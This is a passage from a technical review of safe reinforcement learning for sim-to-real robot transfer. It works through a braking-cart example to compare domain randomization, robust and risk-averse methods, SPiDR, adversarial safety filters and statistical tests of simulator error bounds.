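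Both teams present their narrower error bands as an advantage. In a one-dimensional example with two data points, they compare their networks with the "grey-box" approach, which fits the simulator first and then trains a network on the remaining error. In Treven and colleagues' version, the grey-box prediction was about as accurate, but away from the data its band was much wider. The narrow band was justified here because the true function was a sine wave and the prior consisted of sine waves. If the simulator had the wrong shape, it would be safer for the band to be too wide.

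The experiments also approximate the simulator's samples with a normal distribution, which has a single peak and can therefore remove plausible models from the prior. If the cart's brakes were either dry and strong or wet and weak, the approximation could leave networks for only one of the two cases. Treven and colleagues show this effect in an example with two groups of functions. They recommend a slower estimation method that recovers both groups when the engineer expects a prior with separate groups.

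Neither car study included a safety constraint or proved that the true values lie within the spread of the networks' predictions. Both scored their models by average log-likelihood on test data, which penalises overconfidence but does not check that the bounds hold at every state, as the safety proofs require.

### What every simulator leaves out

Suppose the engineer randomizes the cart's braking rate between 3 and 5 m/s² but does not know about the brake delay. From 2 m/s, the simulated carts stop in 0.40 to 0.67 m. A policy that starts braking 0.70 m from the wall looks safe in every simulator, with at least 3 cm to spare. The real cart rolls 0.10 m before its brakes act and needs 0.77 m in total, so it hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s.

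The real braking rate, 3 m/s², is already within the simulators' range. Adding ten thousand more simulators would not help, because none of them includes the delay before the real cart starts braking. In the first 0.05 s after the command, they all predict that the cart loses 0.03 to 0.05 m/s per 0.01 s step, but the real cart loses no speed. The predictions differ by at most 0.02 m/s, while even the closest is wrong by 0.03 m/s. Any algorithm that turns disagreement between simulators into a cost penalty has the same weakness.

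Real data can make the false confidence worse. Suppose the engineer widens the range of braking rates and records 100 stops from 1 m/s, each with a measurement error of 1 cm. The average stopping distance is then accurate to 0.1 cm. Because the equations include no delay, the posterior centers on 2.3 m/s², the same misleading rate as the earlier fit. Its prediction for a stop from 0.5 m/s is 1.3 cm too short, an error about 50 times the prediction's standard deviation of 0.025 cm. More stops from 1 m/s would narrow the posterior further around the wrong rate.

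DROPO's width can react to a missing effect, because it grows when no single set of parameters explains the recording. Tiboni and colleagues tested this with a simulated one-legged hopping robot. They made its torso 1 kg too light in the simulator and did not let the method correct it. The other masses shifted to compensate:

| Part of the hopper | True mass | Fitted mass |
|---|---|---|
| Torso | 3.53 kg | 2.53 kg (fixed) |
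| Second mass | 3.93 kg | 4.71 ± 0.67 kg |
| Third mass | 2.71 kg | 3.18 ± 0.21 kg |
| Fourth mass | 5.09 kg | 4.39 ± 0.83 kg |

Policies trained on this distribution did almost as well on the correct robot as policies trained on that robot directly. But DROPO only draws values within two standard deviations of the mean, which for the third mass means 2.77 kg or more. The true value is outside that range, and the torso was wrong in every simulator. The correct robot was not in the set of plausible models, so a safety proof based on that set would not have applied to it.

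### Making room for missing effects

An engineer who thinks of the delay can add it to the simulator and randomize it. Accounting for effects that nobody has thought of requires a residual term, which both the Gaussian processes and the function-space priors include.

| Construction | What its spread represents | Effects missing from the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed simulator plus residual | distance from real data, scaled by the assumed gap G | covered if they fit the kernel's assumptions |
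| Distribution over parameters | doubt about the parameters (BayesSim) or variation needed to explain the data (DROPO) | not covered, though other parameters may partly compensate |
| Networks with simulator and residual in the prior | doubt about the parameters and about the gap | covered on the same condition, if training preserves the spread |

The residual makes the robot more cautious everywhere, even where the simulator is right. The weakest simulated cart needs 67 cm to stop. With β = 2, a residual of G = 2 cm moves the braking point to 71 cm from the wall, and the cart still crashes. With G = 10 cm, it brakes at 87 cm and stops 10 cm short of the wall.

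Like the simulator, a residual can represent a delay only if the state records recent commands or the time since the last one. Otherwise, the model treats the delay's effect as noise. Independent noise tends to average out over many steps, but the delay affects five steps in a row at the start of every stop. Rothfuss and colleagues knew that their car took about 80 ms to act on commands, so they could add the last three actions, which cover 100 ms, to the state. This increased the state from 6 to 12 dimensions.

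Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret note that the data needed for a good model mostly grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. Fitting the simulator and the residual together takes longer. One run of the two-link arm experiment took about 24 hours on a 16-core computer, compared with 15 hours when the simulator stayed fixed.

Measurements can guide the choice of G only in states the robot has already visited. At 1 m/s, the real cart needs 5 cm more stopping distance than the weakest simulated one. If the engineer sets G to 5 cm, two standard deviations just cover the extra 10 cm needed at 2 m/s. At 4 m/s, the delay adds 20 cm, which exceeds this margin, and the cart hits the wall.

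## How is a first policy made safe for every plausible version of the robot?

Suppose the engineer's prior for the braking cart consists of three equally likely simulators, in which the cart stops from 2 m/s in 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 m. The real cart needs 0.77 m, which is within this range. The engineer needs a policy for the cart's first run, before any real data exist. The usual method, domain randomization, trains one policy on all three simulators to improve its average result.

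### Why a safe average is not enough

With a safety budget d, domain randomization solves

maximise the average of J_r(π, f) subject to the average of J_c(π, f) ≤ d,

where both averages run over the simulators f. Let a collision cost 1, and let the budget be 0.4 expected collisions per run. A policy that brakes 0.75 m from the wall stops in time in two simulators and collides in the third. Its average cost is 0.33, which is within the budget. The real cart hits the wall at about 0.3 m/s, and it does so in every run.

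An average of 0.33 can mean that every cart collides in a third of its runs, or that a third of the carts collide in all of them. The budget treats these cases alike, but the engineer has only one cart, and its brakes are the same in every run. Training makes this worse, because braking at 0.60 m has the same average cost as braking at 0.75 m, and a learner rewarded for braking late will choose 0.60 m.

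A wider range of simulators does not reliably make the policy safer. If the engineer adds three carts with excellent brakes, the average cost of braking at 0.75 m falls to 0.17, although the real cart still crashes. On a simulated race car, As and colleagues widened the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 up to 0.1–0.9, and the policies still broke the constraint on a test car with more detailed physics.

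### Requiring safety under the worst model

A *robust CMDP* replaces the averages with worst cases over the set of plausible models F₀:

maximise min J_r(π, f) subject to max J_c(π, f) ≤ d, with f ranging over F₀.

A policy that always brakes at the same point must therefore brake at least 1.0 m from the wall, so the real cart stops in time. If the task is to stop close to the wall, this caution worsens performance, because the cart with the best brakes stops 0.6 m short of it.

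Solving a robust CMDP is hard because the worst model can depend on the policy. The cart's worst model always has the weakest brakes and the longest delay, but for a walking robot, low friction may be worst for a policy that takes long steps and high friction for one that drags its feet. Each change to the policy therefore requires a new search through the models, and training makes millions of changes.

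The worst model for reward can also differ from the worst one for safety, a difficulty that As and colleagues credit Kitamura and colleagues (2024) with identifying. The cart with the strongest brakes earns the least reward for stopping close to the wall, while the one with the weakest brakes is the most likely to hit it. This is a problem for the many CMDP algorithms that combine reward and cost into a single weighted sum, because no single cart gives the worst case of both.

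Sometimes no policy is good enough for every model. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) considers two environments in which the same state calls for different actions, and the wrong action loses at least δ in future reward. If a policy takes the action suited to the first environment with probability p, it loses at least (1 − p)·δ in the first environment and at least p·δ in the second. So it loses at least δ/2 in one of them, however much simulated data it trains on.

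Han and Feng note that the same problem affects safety. If a robot's steering may pull left or right in a narrow corridor, a correction that keeps one version safe will drive the other into the wall. They therefore also give the policy an estimate, based on recent transitions, of which environment it is in. In a very narrow corridor, the robot could still hit the wall before this estimate is available.

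### Giving the bad models more weight

A compromise between the average and the worst case is to count bad models more heavily. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this with an algorithm called RAMU. At each step, it draws several possible next states, estimates the future cost of each, and sorts them from worst to best:

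cost estimate(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ · Σᵢ wᵢ · (future cost from next state i)

Equal weights wᵢ would give the ordinary average. RAMU takes its weights from a *risk measure*, a rule that turns a spread of possible costs into one number. The experiments use the Wang transform, which replaces a probability u with

g(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + 0.75),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With five next states, the weights are 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%, so the worst outcome counts for almost half. For reward, the algorithm sorts the outcomes the other way round.

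Applying the Wang transform once to a whole run of the cart would raise the probability of a collision from 1/3 to 0.63. Braking at 0.75 m would then exceed the budget of 0.4, so the policy would have to brake at 1.0 m.

RAMU does not need several simulators. It takes a transition from a single training environment and stretches or shrinks the change in each coordinate of the state by a random factor:

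perturbed next state = s + (s′ − s) · (1 + x), with x between −0.2 and 0.2.

This is convenient, but it limits the errors the method can anticipate. In the original simulator, braking slows the cart by 0.04 m/s per step, so the perturbed steps range from 0.032 to 0.048 m/s. The real cart doesn't slow down at all during the delay and then loses 0.03 m/s per step, and both values lie outside that range. A coordinate that never changes in training, such as sideways position in a simulator without skidding, also stays fixed in the perturbed transitions.

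By the accompanying theorem, RAMU's problem is equivalent to a worst case over *distributions* of models. The policy must keep average cost within the budget even if an imaginary opponent shifts probability towards the bad models, within limits set by the risk measure. The opponent cannot give any weight to a model that the original distribution excludes. The theorem therefore covers only the chosen perturbations and does not show that they match a real robot. This is why Queeney and Benosman claim robustness guarantees while As and colleagues describe RAMU as lacking formal safety guarantees.

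The proof also lets the opponent choose a different distribution for every state and action. The opponent could make a car pull left beside the left wall and right beside the right wall, although no single car does both. This freedom makes the mathematics manageable, but it also makes the policy more cautious than necessary.

Queeney and Benosman tested the policies on five simulated tasks with altered physics. Reward and cost in the table are relative to those of a standard safe learning algorithm trained in one environment.

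| Method | Policies within the budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization, parameter varied in the tests | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RAMU with equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU with the Wang transform | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Training against an adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

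Domain randomization did well when the engineer varied the right parameter and was little better than no randomization otherwise. Compared with the better version of domain randomization, RAMU earned about 5% less reward but was four percentage points safer. It still earned more reward than the standard algorithm, whose policies performed poorly under the altered physics. The effect of caution on reward therefore depends on how well a less cautious policy would have done on the real robot.

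*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) takes a stricter approach than RAMU, guarding against the worst model instead of the worst distribution of models. It met the constraint in 87% of test environments, compared with 80% for RAMU, but earned slightly lower reward. A 13% failure rate is still high for a robot that could hurt someone, and all of these tests were simulated.

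### Training a guide with disturbed actions

Wrong dynamics can affect a policy in much the same way as a disturbed command. For example, brakes that are 20% too weak have roughly the same effect as a brake command reduced by 20%. An engineer can therefore disturb the commands in a single simulator instead of building many simulators.

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use this idea to train a *guide*, a policy that later protects a learner on the target system. The guide trains without a task. It earns a bonus for moving around and has to keep its safety cost within a budget, while the training program mixes a disturbance into each action:

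action = (1 − α) · guide's action + α · disturbance

The disturbance is either random noise or the output of an adversary, a second policy that tries to maximise the cost. Zubia and colleagues also tried replacing the disturbance with a bonus for unpredictable actions. On the target system, a new policy called the student learns the task. The student acts until the first unsafe step of an episode, and then the guide takes over. This use of a student and a guide comes from *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023). According to Zubia and colleagues, the safety guarantee in that paper required the safety-relevant dynamics to be the same in the simulator and the target system.

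Their own theorem removes this requirement. If the guide is safe for all dynamics within a distance δ of the simulator's, and δ is large enough to include every plausible target, the guide is safe on the target. The target must also use the same actions, have at least as large a budget, and provide the state information that determines the safety cost. The proof is short because the condition already assumes most of the conclusion. It is harder to find which α produces which δ. Zubia and colleagues acknowledge that a formula exists only in special cases, so they chose α by experiment.

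The guides were tested in three simulated obstacle courses, on 64 combinations of mass and friction. Both ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times their training values. The table gives the expected cost under the worst combination for guides trained with random noise.

| Course | Budget | No noise | α = 0.12 | α = 0.23 | α = 0.29 | α = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed hazard | 5 | 805 | 874 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 135 |
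| Five hazards that change position | 8 | 863 | 843 | 91 | 96 | 272 |
| Eight hazards and eight movable vases | 25 | 537 | 90 | 286 | 859 | 834 |

Noise made a large difference on the easiest course, where two guides met the budget in all 64 combinations. On the other two courses, no guide did this with either kind of disturbance. On the hardest course, α = 0.29 gave a worse result than no noise. Zubia and colleagues caution that the values come from one batch of guides, so chance may explain much of the difference between noise levels.

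A robust guide is not always useful. A policy that does nothing is safe on almost any robot, but it cannot help a student that is already in danger. On the five-hazard course with a heavy robot and a slippery floor, a student with a robust guide had almost no safety cost from the first episode. On the easiest course, however, a guide that was safe in all 64 combinations protected its student very poorly in the worst of them. None of these experiments used a physical robot.

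### SPiDR: charging for disagreement

SPiDR keeps domain randomization and changes only the cost. Recall that the Wasserstein bound limits the real cost to the simulated cost plus γ·L_C/(1−γ) times the distance W between real and simulated next states. As and colleagues turn the second term into a penalty on each step. Nobody can compute this penalty without real data, so they replace it with the disagreement among simulators:

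penalised cost(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ · v(s, a)

Here v(s, a) is the variance of the next state across n simulators that start from the same state and take the same action, added up over the components of the state. The weight λ sets the degree of pessimism. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a batch of simulators with random physical parameters, as in ordinary domain randomization. For each one, draw n more to serve as its *ensemble*.
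2. In each simulator of the batch, let the policy choose an action, and record the next state, reward and cost.
3. Pass the same state and action to the n ensemble members, and calculate the variance v of their predictions.
4. Add λ·v to the recorded cost, and continue the run from the next state found in step 2.
5. Train the policy on these runs with any CMDP algorithm, using the original budget d.

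The three simulated carts move the same way while rolling but differently when braking. Suppose the penalties for these differences add up to 0.1 over one stop. The total for braking at 0.75 m is then about 0.43, which exceeds the budget of 0.4, while the total for braking at 1.0 m is only the penalty. The trained policy therefore brakes at 1.0 m, and the real cart stops in time. With a smaller λ, the penalties might total 0.05, and braking at 0.75 m would stay within the budget. If λ were large enough for the penalties to total 0.5, every stop from 2 m/s would exceed the budget, and the cart would have to drive more slowly.

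An engineer could also lower the budget in simulation. In tests by As and colleagues on a real race car, simulated budgets of 7.5 and 0 reduced the cost but left it above the limit, partly because the algorithm failed to reach zero cost even in simulation. A lower budget also penalises all driving alike, whereas v concentrates the penalty on actions whose outcome depends on the uncertain parameters. On a simulated pole, for example, v rose with the force applied and was highest near the upright position, where small errors grow fastest.

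### What the SPiDR theorem assumes

The main theorem says that a policy trained with the penalised cost is safe on the real robot. It assumes that the penalty is at least γ·L_C/(1−γ) · W at every state and action, with W measured for the simulator that is furthest from the real robot. Its proof is a chain of inequalities:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + average gap term ≤ average penalised cost ≤ d

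The theorem also assumes that the constant L_C exists, W is finite, and some policy meets the tightened constraint. If no policy does, As and colleagues recommend using a better simulator or learning safely on the robot.

The algorithm uses λ·v in place of the penalty in the theorem, so safety depends on whether λ·v is large enough. A second theorem bounds the distance at a given state and action, with high probability, by

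W ≤ C₁·v + C₂·ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n.

Adding ensemble members shrinks the last two terms but not ε, which limits how far the real dynamics may lie from the mixture of simulators. This distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is infinite if the robot can do something that no simulator in the mixture ever does. For a cart without noise, an unmodelled brake delay would make it infinite.

The theorem also requires the simulators to disagree by some minimum amount everywhere. Variance is a squared quantity, so halving all disagreements reduces v to a quarter, while the real error might only halve. The assumed minimum keeps v from approaching zero, so a large enough λ can make up for the other terms in the bound. How large λ must be depends on L_C and ε, which describe the real robot, so the theorem guarantees that a safe λ exists under these assumptions but does not give its value. Errors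 that all the simulators share also do not show up as disagreement.

Tests that transfer policies between simulators support using the penalty as a rule of thumb. In six tasks with altered physics, SPiDR always stayed within the budget, while plain domain randomization never did. The average penalty exceeded the difference between training and test costs in all six, though only barely for a walking humanoid. In the race car task, the test simulator included tyre forces that the training simulators ignored. Only SPiDR stayed within the budget in that task, which suggests that a general increase in caution can sometimes compensate for an effect missing from the training simulators.

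As and colleagues varied the number of members, n, from 1 to 128 on three of the simulated tasks. With one member there is no variance, so there is no penalty. Eight or more were enough to stay within the budget, and using up to 32 added little to the training time. The figure of eight comes from only these three tasks, and a robot with many uncertain parameters might need more.

### SPiDR on two real robots

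The hardware trials used a radio-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. As and colleagues trained five policies per method from different random seeds and ran each policy five times on the car or ten times on the Go1.

| | Race car | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | reach a goal past obstacles | follow speed and turning commands |
| Safety cost | energy of collisions, leaving the arena | steps with a joint beyond 75% of its limit |
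| Domain randomization | within budget in simulation, far over it on the car | within budget in simulation, far over it on the robot |
| SPiDR | within budget | within budget |
| SPiDR's reward on hardware | higher than domain randomization | similar drop from simulation for both |

Caution improved the car's performance, because the bolder policies often overshot the goal. It did not clearly reduce the Go1's performance. The Go1 results were similar when the team switched to PPO, another common learning algorithm.

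RAMU followed the commands in only 12% of its trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all of its trials without falling. This is weak evidence against risk measures, because RAMU trained in a single simulator without domain randomization. As and colleagues think that is probably why it failed, and note that the two techniques could work together.

SPiDR's first run on the real robot can be safe without any real data if the initial λ is large enough, but its good performance comes from later runs, which use real data to tune λ. As and colleagues measure the typical size of v in simulation, then pick a range of λ that makes the penalty about as large as the cost of an unsafe step. They start on the real robot with the largest value and lower it until the measured cost approaches the budget. On the race car, they tested values from 45 to 65, and at 45 the car met the constraint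 and still reached the goal.

The trials are convincing about domain randomization because large violations show up after a few runs. They are much weaker evidence about rare failures. If a policy has no accidents in five independent runs, its accident rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. That upper limit falls to 26% after ten accident-free runs and 6% after 50. Pooling the runs of all five Go1 policies gives 50, but an engineer who trains a sixth policy has evidence from only five training runs. The Go1's safety cost is also based on a soft joint limit, set well before the mechanical one, so the trials did not directly measure damage.

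### Filters trained against an adversary

A safety filter overrides the task policy only when the policy's action would be dangerous. An engineer can build one from simulation by setting up a zero-sum game in which the robot tries to stay safe and an adversary tries to make it fail. For the cart, the adversary would pick the weakest brakes and longest delay that the prior allows. With the cart moving at 2 m/s, the filter would let it roll freely until it is 1.0 m from the wall, and then brake.

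*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies this to robots that play against each other, including a simulated game with 62 observed quantities and 12 motor commands. It uses an algorithm from *MAGICS* (2024) that trains three networks together: a fallback policy, an adversary and a safety critic. When the task policy proposes an action, the filter simulates the adversary's worst reply and changes the action if necessary.

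An exact solution of the game would give a perfect filter for the modelled robot and the allowed disturbances, but the game has too many variables to solve exactly. *MAGICS* provably converges to a *local* solution, in which neither side can improve by making a small change to its policy. A very different attack might still defeat the robot, so a filter that withstands its training adversary is not necessarily safe under every plausible model.

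The definition of safety also affects how much performance a filter costs. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a Unitree Go2 had to jump across a gap while a trained disturbance policy pushed its body with up to 30 N, about the weight of a 3 kg load. The safety margin covered the body's height and tilt and any contact with parts other than the feet. The paper compares three filters over 1,000 simulated episodes each:

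- A filter that only avoided failure rarely completed the jump.
- One that also aimed for the far side often got there, but it did not protect the landing.
- One that required the robot to cross, land and then remain safe had a significantly higher success rate than both.

The last filter also worked in a hardware demonstration, where the robot crossed the gap, landed safely and stayed safe. The simulated tests cover model errors only to the extent that the errors resemble a push on the body. A delay in the leg motors, for example, might have effects that no push reproduces.

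### An intermediate simulator

The adversary can only exploit what the simulator contains. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a "lab" stage between the basic simulator and the robot. In the basic simulator, one policy learns the task and a backup policy learns to avoid failure. The task policy then continues to learn in the lab, which is a more realistic environment. A *shield* checks each action with the backup policy's safety critic and gives control to the backup policy when the action looks unsafe.

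If the first simulator omits the cart's brake delay, the shield lets the cart brake too late. A lab simulator that includes the delay will show the cart crashing, and the engineer can correct the shield before any damage is done. Otherwise, the first crash happens on the real cart.

Hsu and colleagues also use the lab results to calculate a lower bound on expected performance and safety in new environments. The bound relies on the new environments coming from the same distribution as the lab environments, so differences between the lab and reality can invalidate it. The team tested the method on indoor navigation, including trials with a real four-legged robot. As and colleagues credit the method with strong results on hardware but designed SPiDR to avoid the resources needed for an intermediate simulator. For a cart, a more detailed brake model adds little computation. For a legged robot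 on soft ground, accurate contact physics may be too slow for training, and the engineer may have to reserve the better simulator for a short period of fine-tuning.

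## How is the prior model tested against the robot, and what if it fails?

A policy that is safe on every plausible model protects the robot only if the robot behaves like one of those models. An engineer can check this by comparing the prior model's predictions with recordings from the robot. The tests below examine the model independently of any policy, in order from weakest to strongest. Even the strongest test covers only the kind of motion in the recordings.

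### Predicting the next step

The simplest test uses *held-out data*, recordings the engineer did not use to fit the model. The engineer puts the model into each recorded state, applies the recorded action, and compares the predicted next state with the recorded one, usually by root-mean-square error. Holding out whole runs is best, because neighbouring steps of one run are almost identical, and a model fitted to one will predict the other well.

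A small error in this test is weak evidence of safety. After the brake delay, the braking cart's simulator is wrong by only 0.01 m/s per step. If the speed sensor has random noise of 0.02 m/s, the noise hides this error at any single step. But the error always has the same sign, so the engineer should also check the average signed error. Over 100 braking steps from different runs, the noise in that average falls to about 0.003 m/s, which is low enough for the 0.01 m/s error to show.

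### Replaying a whole recording

In a replay, the simulator starts in a recorded state and runs on the recorded commands for many steps without correction. The test measures the distance between the simulated and recorded states at every step, because the final distance alone can hide an error such as a missing delay. For example, a simulated cart that brakes at 2.3 m/s² with no delay stops from 1 m/s in exactly the right place, but halfway through the stop, the real cart is more than 1 cm ahead of it.

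The test needs unbroken recordings with accurate timing. If the command clock runs 0.05 s ahead of the sensor clock, the cart's brake delay disappears from the data.

Replays are hard to interpret for robots that balance. The recorded commands corrected the real robot's tilts, so a simulated robot that tilts slightly differently will fall over under the same commands, even in a good simulator. Replaying short clips reduces this problem but, as in fitting, misses errors that build up slowly.

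### Counting how often the error bounds hold

A third test checks the model's uncertainty estimates. The engineer counts how many held-out outcomes fall inside the predicted intervals. About 95 of 100 outcomes should fall inside their 95% intervals. If all 100 do, the intervals may be wider than necessary.

To be 95% confident that an interval contains the outcome at least 99% of the time, an engineer needs 299 independent outcomes, all inside the interval. Consecutive steps of one run are not independent, so 299 steps from a three-second recording are not enough.

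The count is also an average over the test data, whereas the safety proofs need the bounds to hold at every state at once. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) tested this stricter requirement in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. They generated 100 random functions, drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each, and fitted a Gaussian process to each data set. The error band extended two standard deviations on each side, which for a normal distribution contains about 95% of values. The true function left the band somewhere in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 cases, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. The data covered only a quarter of the range on which the team checked the band, so the experiment also tested extrapolation.

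### Bounding the gap from sampled errors

A more formal approach turns a sample of errors into a bound with a stated confidence. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, draw N random pairs of state and command, run each on the robot for one model step, and take the largest error:

Λ = max over the N samples of ‖observed next state − predicted next state‖

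If the samples are independent, then with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, a new sample from the same distribution has an error of at most Λ with probability at least 1 − ε. This is because Λ is too small only if none of the N samples came from the worst ε of the distribution, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^N. Conformal prediction, a widely used family of methods for building intervals from past errors, relies on a similar argument. In its simplest form, the next error is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1, so it exceeds all the earlier ones with probability at most 1/(N + 1).

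The next table gives the number of samples for 95% confidence. Its last column assumes a robot with 30 steps per second.

| Share of steps within Λ | Samples needed | Steps per minute that may exceed Λ, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 299 | 18 |
| 99.5% | 598 | 9 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 0.2 |

Akella and colleagues applied the method to small wheeled robots and a four-legged robot, modelling both as a simple vehicle that drives forward and turns. For the wheeled robots, 600 samples gave a bound of Λ = 0.198 at the 99.5% level, and a check against 2,400 samples supported it. The bound mixes metres and radians because the state includes the heading. It is large compared with the modelled vehicle's motion in one 0.033 s step, which is at most 7 mm forward and 0.10 rad of turning. For the four-legged robot, 100 samples gave a bound at the 97% level.

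The team then added random disturbances of up to this size to the model, chose controllers that did well in the disturbed simulation, and ran them on hardware. All 40 runs on the wheeled robots and all 10 on the four-legged robot succeeded. At 95% confidence, 40 successes in 40 runs are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 7%.

As the table shows, a 99.5% bound allows an error above it about every seven seconds, and nothing limits the size of that error. For a guarantee that covers a whole run, it is more efficient to sample whole runs. If the engineer records the largest error in each of 59 independent runs, the same formula gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of further runs will stay below the highest of these 59 errors, provided the further runs come from the same distribution, including the same policy.

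### A bound that depends on state and command

A single number Λ makes the robot as cautious on an open floor as it is while braking. A *simulation-gap function* instead gives a separate bound for each state and command. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, define it for a simple model f and a noisy simulator f̂ by

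|average of f̂(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u),

with one such inequality for each component of the state x. To find γ, they place sample points so densely that every state lies within a distance r of one of them. At each point, they try every command many times and average the results. They then fit a function g that lies above all the measured gaps, and set

γ(x, u) = g(x, u) + L·r + δ.

L is the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the model, the simulator and g, so L·r accounts for the states between sample points. δ accounts for noise in the averages, and its size depends on an assumed bound on the variance.

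This takes far more data than a single Λ. In one example, a wheeled robot has three state variables and 441 possible commands, with r = 0.017 and 1,000 repetitions. By volume alone, covering the states takes almost 5 million points, which means more than two trillion one-step trials. The reported collection time of 8.7 hours is hard to reconcile with that count, and no physical robot could run nearly that many trials.

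In 1,000 simulated runs past obstacles, the new controller never collided, while a controller designed with an earlier gap function collided in 44. The earlier function, from *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024), assumed a simulator without noise. However, the new controller's guarantee applies only to the average path, so some runs can still hit an obstacle that the average path clears. The proof also bounds the chance of a wrong average separately for each state and command, which does not establish that all the averages are right at once.

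Both the simulation gap function γ and its predecessor measure the gap between a simple model and a simulator. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator is close to reality and leave measurements on real systems to future work. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) uses a neural network for γ and warns that training alone does not guarantee that the bound holds at points outside the training data.

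### Missing data near the limits

All these tests use data from safe operation, but the guarantee matters most near the limits of safety. Akella and colleagues collected their samples by driving to random points with a working controller, and their four-legged robot walked at no more than 0.15 m/s. The resulting bound is evidence only about slow walking, not about running or falling. Similarly, the cart's engineer can test thousands of stops from 1 m/s without learning whether the bound holds at 2 m/s.

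Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, prove that more data of the same kind cannot solve this. They consider a simulator that was correct when it was fitted, and a real system that may have changed since. If the current policy never takes some action in some state, the recordings do not determine what that action would do now. Regular refitting doesn't help either. When the model has a separate entry for each state and action, the entry for an untried action never changes.

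In their example, the untried action slowly becomes better than the one in use, and the reward lost by ignoring it grows with the square of the time. On a robot, an untried action that becomes worse is more worrying. If the cart always brakes gently, its recordings won't show that its emergency brake has worn out.

Finding such a change has a price. Suppose each trial of the unused action costs at least p in expected reward if nothing has changed. A detection method with a false alarm rate of at most α and a chance of at most ϑ of missing a real change then has an expected cost, when nothing has changed, of at least

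p · (1 − α − ϑ).

With α = 5% and ϑ = 10%, that is 0.85p. A budget on these trials therefore limits how reliably the engineer can detect a change. If each of ten reviews allows trials with a total expected cost of 0.01p, the chance of detection is at most 10 percentage points above the false alarm rate.

Parikh and colleagues also show that data on familiar actions can determine the outcomes of untried ones if both depend on the same few unknowns in a known way. For example, stops from 0.5 and 1 m/s determine the cart's braking rate and delay, which can be used to calculate its stopping distance from 2 m/s using basic physics. The calculation will be wrong if the brakes weaken at higher speed.

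They compared several strategies for collecting data on a simulated fleet of vending machines, where an action is the size of an order:

- If a stocking mistake was cheap, no strategy beat the original policy by more than a few percent.
- If mistakes were expensive and demand changed at only a few machines, refitting a structured model to ordinary sales data did best when those data did not directly show the change.
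- If mistakes were expensive and demand changed at many machines, randomized trials on a sample of machines did best in most scenarios.

Losses from unrestricted exploration have no limit and can end in bankruptcy, which the study treats as unrecoverable. The trials have a budget, but the simulator calculates their expected cost, so an inaccurate simulator can underestimate it. A fleet operator can also try an action on a few machines without risking the rest, which is impossible with a single robot.

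### Why matching success rates do not validate safety margins

Developers often run several policies both in simulation and on the robot, and report the correlation between the two sets of success rates. A high correlation is good evidence that policies that do better in simulation also do better on the robot, but a constant error in the predicted success rates doesn't lower it. Suppose five policies succeed in 95, 90, 80, 60 and 40% of simulated runs, and in 75, 70, 60, 40 and 20% of real ones. The correlation is 1, although every policy fails 20 percentage points more often than predicted.

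When the cart brakes from 2 m/s, its simulator overestimates the final distance from the wall by 27 cm, wherever braking starts. Simulated and real distances therefore correlate perfectly across cautious policies, but a policy that stops the cart 20 cm from the wall in simulation makes the real cart hit it.

Success rates also leave out the information needed to validate a safety margin. A stop 1 mm from the wall counts as much as a stop at 30 cm, and a robot can complete its task after grazing a bystander. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robotic manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn against treating task success as direct evidence of safety, and they separate formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence. A correlation between success rates is empirical evidence about performance. To validate a margin, the engineer has to compare the safety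 quantity itself, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle, and look at the largest errors in the dangerous direction.

### When the real robot is outside the set

If the real robot is not among the plausible models, the safety proof does not apply. The robot may still be safe by luck, or it may crash on its first run.

New data can expose a wrong prior, because an outcome that falls outside the predicted range by more than noise can explain rules out every model in the set. But the warning may come too late. Under the narrow prior, with braking rates of 3.5 to 4.5 m/s² and no delay, the cart starts braking 0.57 m from the wall. Every model in this prior predicts that the cart slows by at least 0.17 m/s in the first 0.05 s. The real cart does not slow at all in that time, and a decent speed sensor detects this at once. By then, the cart is 0.47 m from the wall and needs 0.67 m to stop,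 so it hits the wall at about 1.1 m/s.

A test at low speed reveals the same error harmlessly. If the cart starts braking 20 cm from the wall at 0.5 m/s, the prior predicts that it will stop within 3.6 cm. The cart actually takes 6.7 cm to stop, so the engineer learns that the prior is wrong while the cart is still 13 cm from the wall. The best early experiments are therefore those that would clearly expose a wrong prior without causing damage.

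### Assumptions that data cannot confirm

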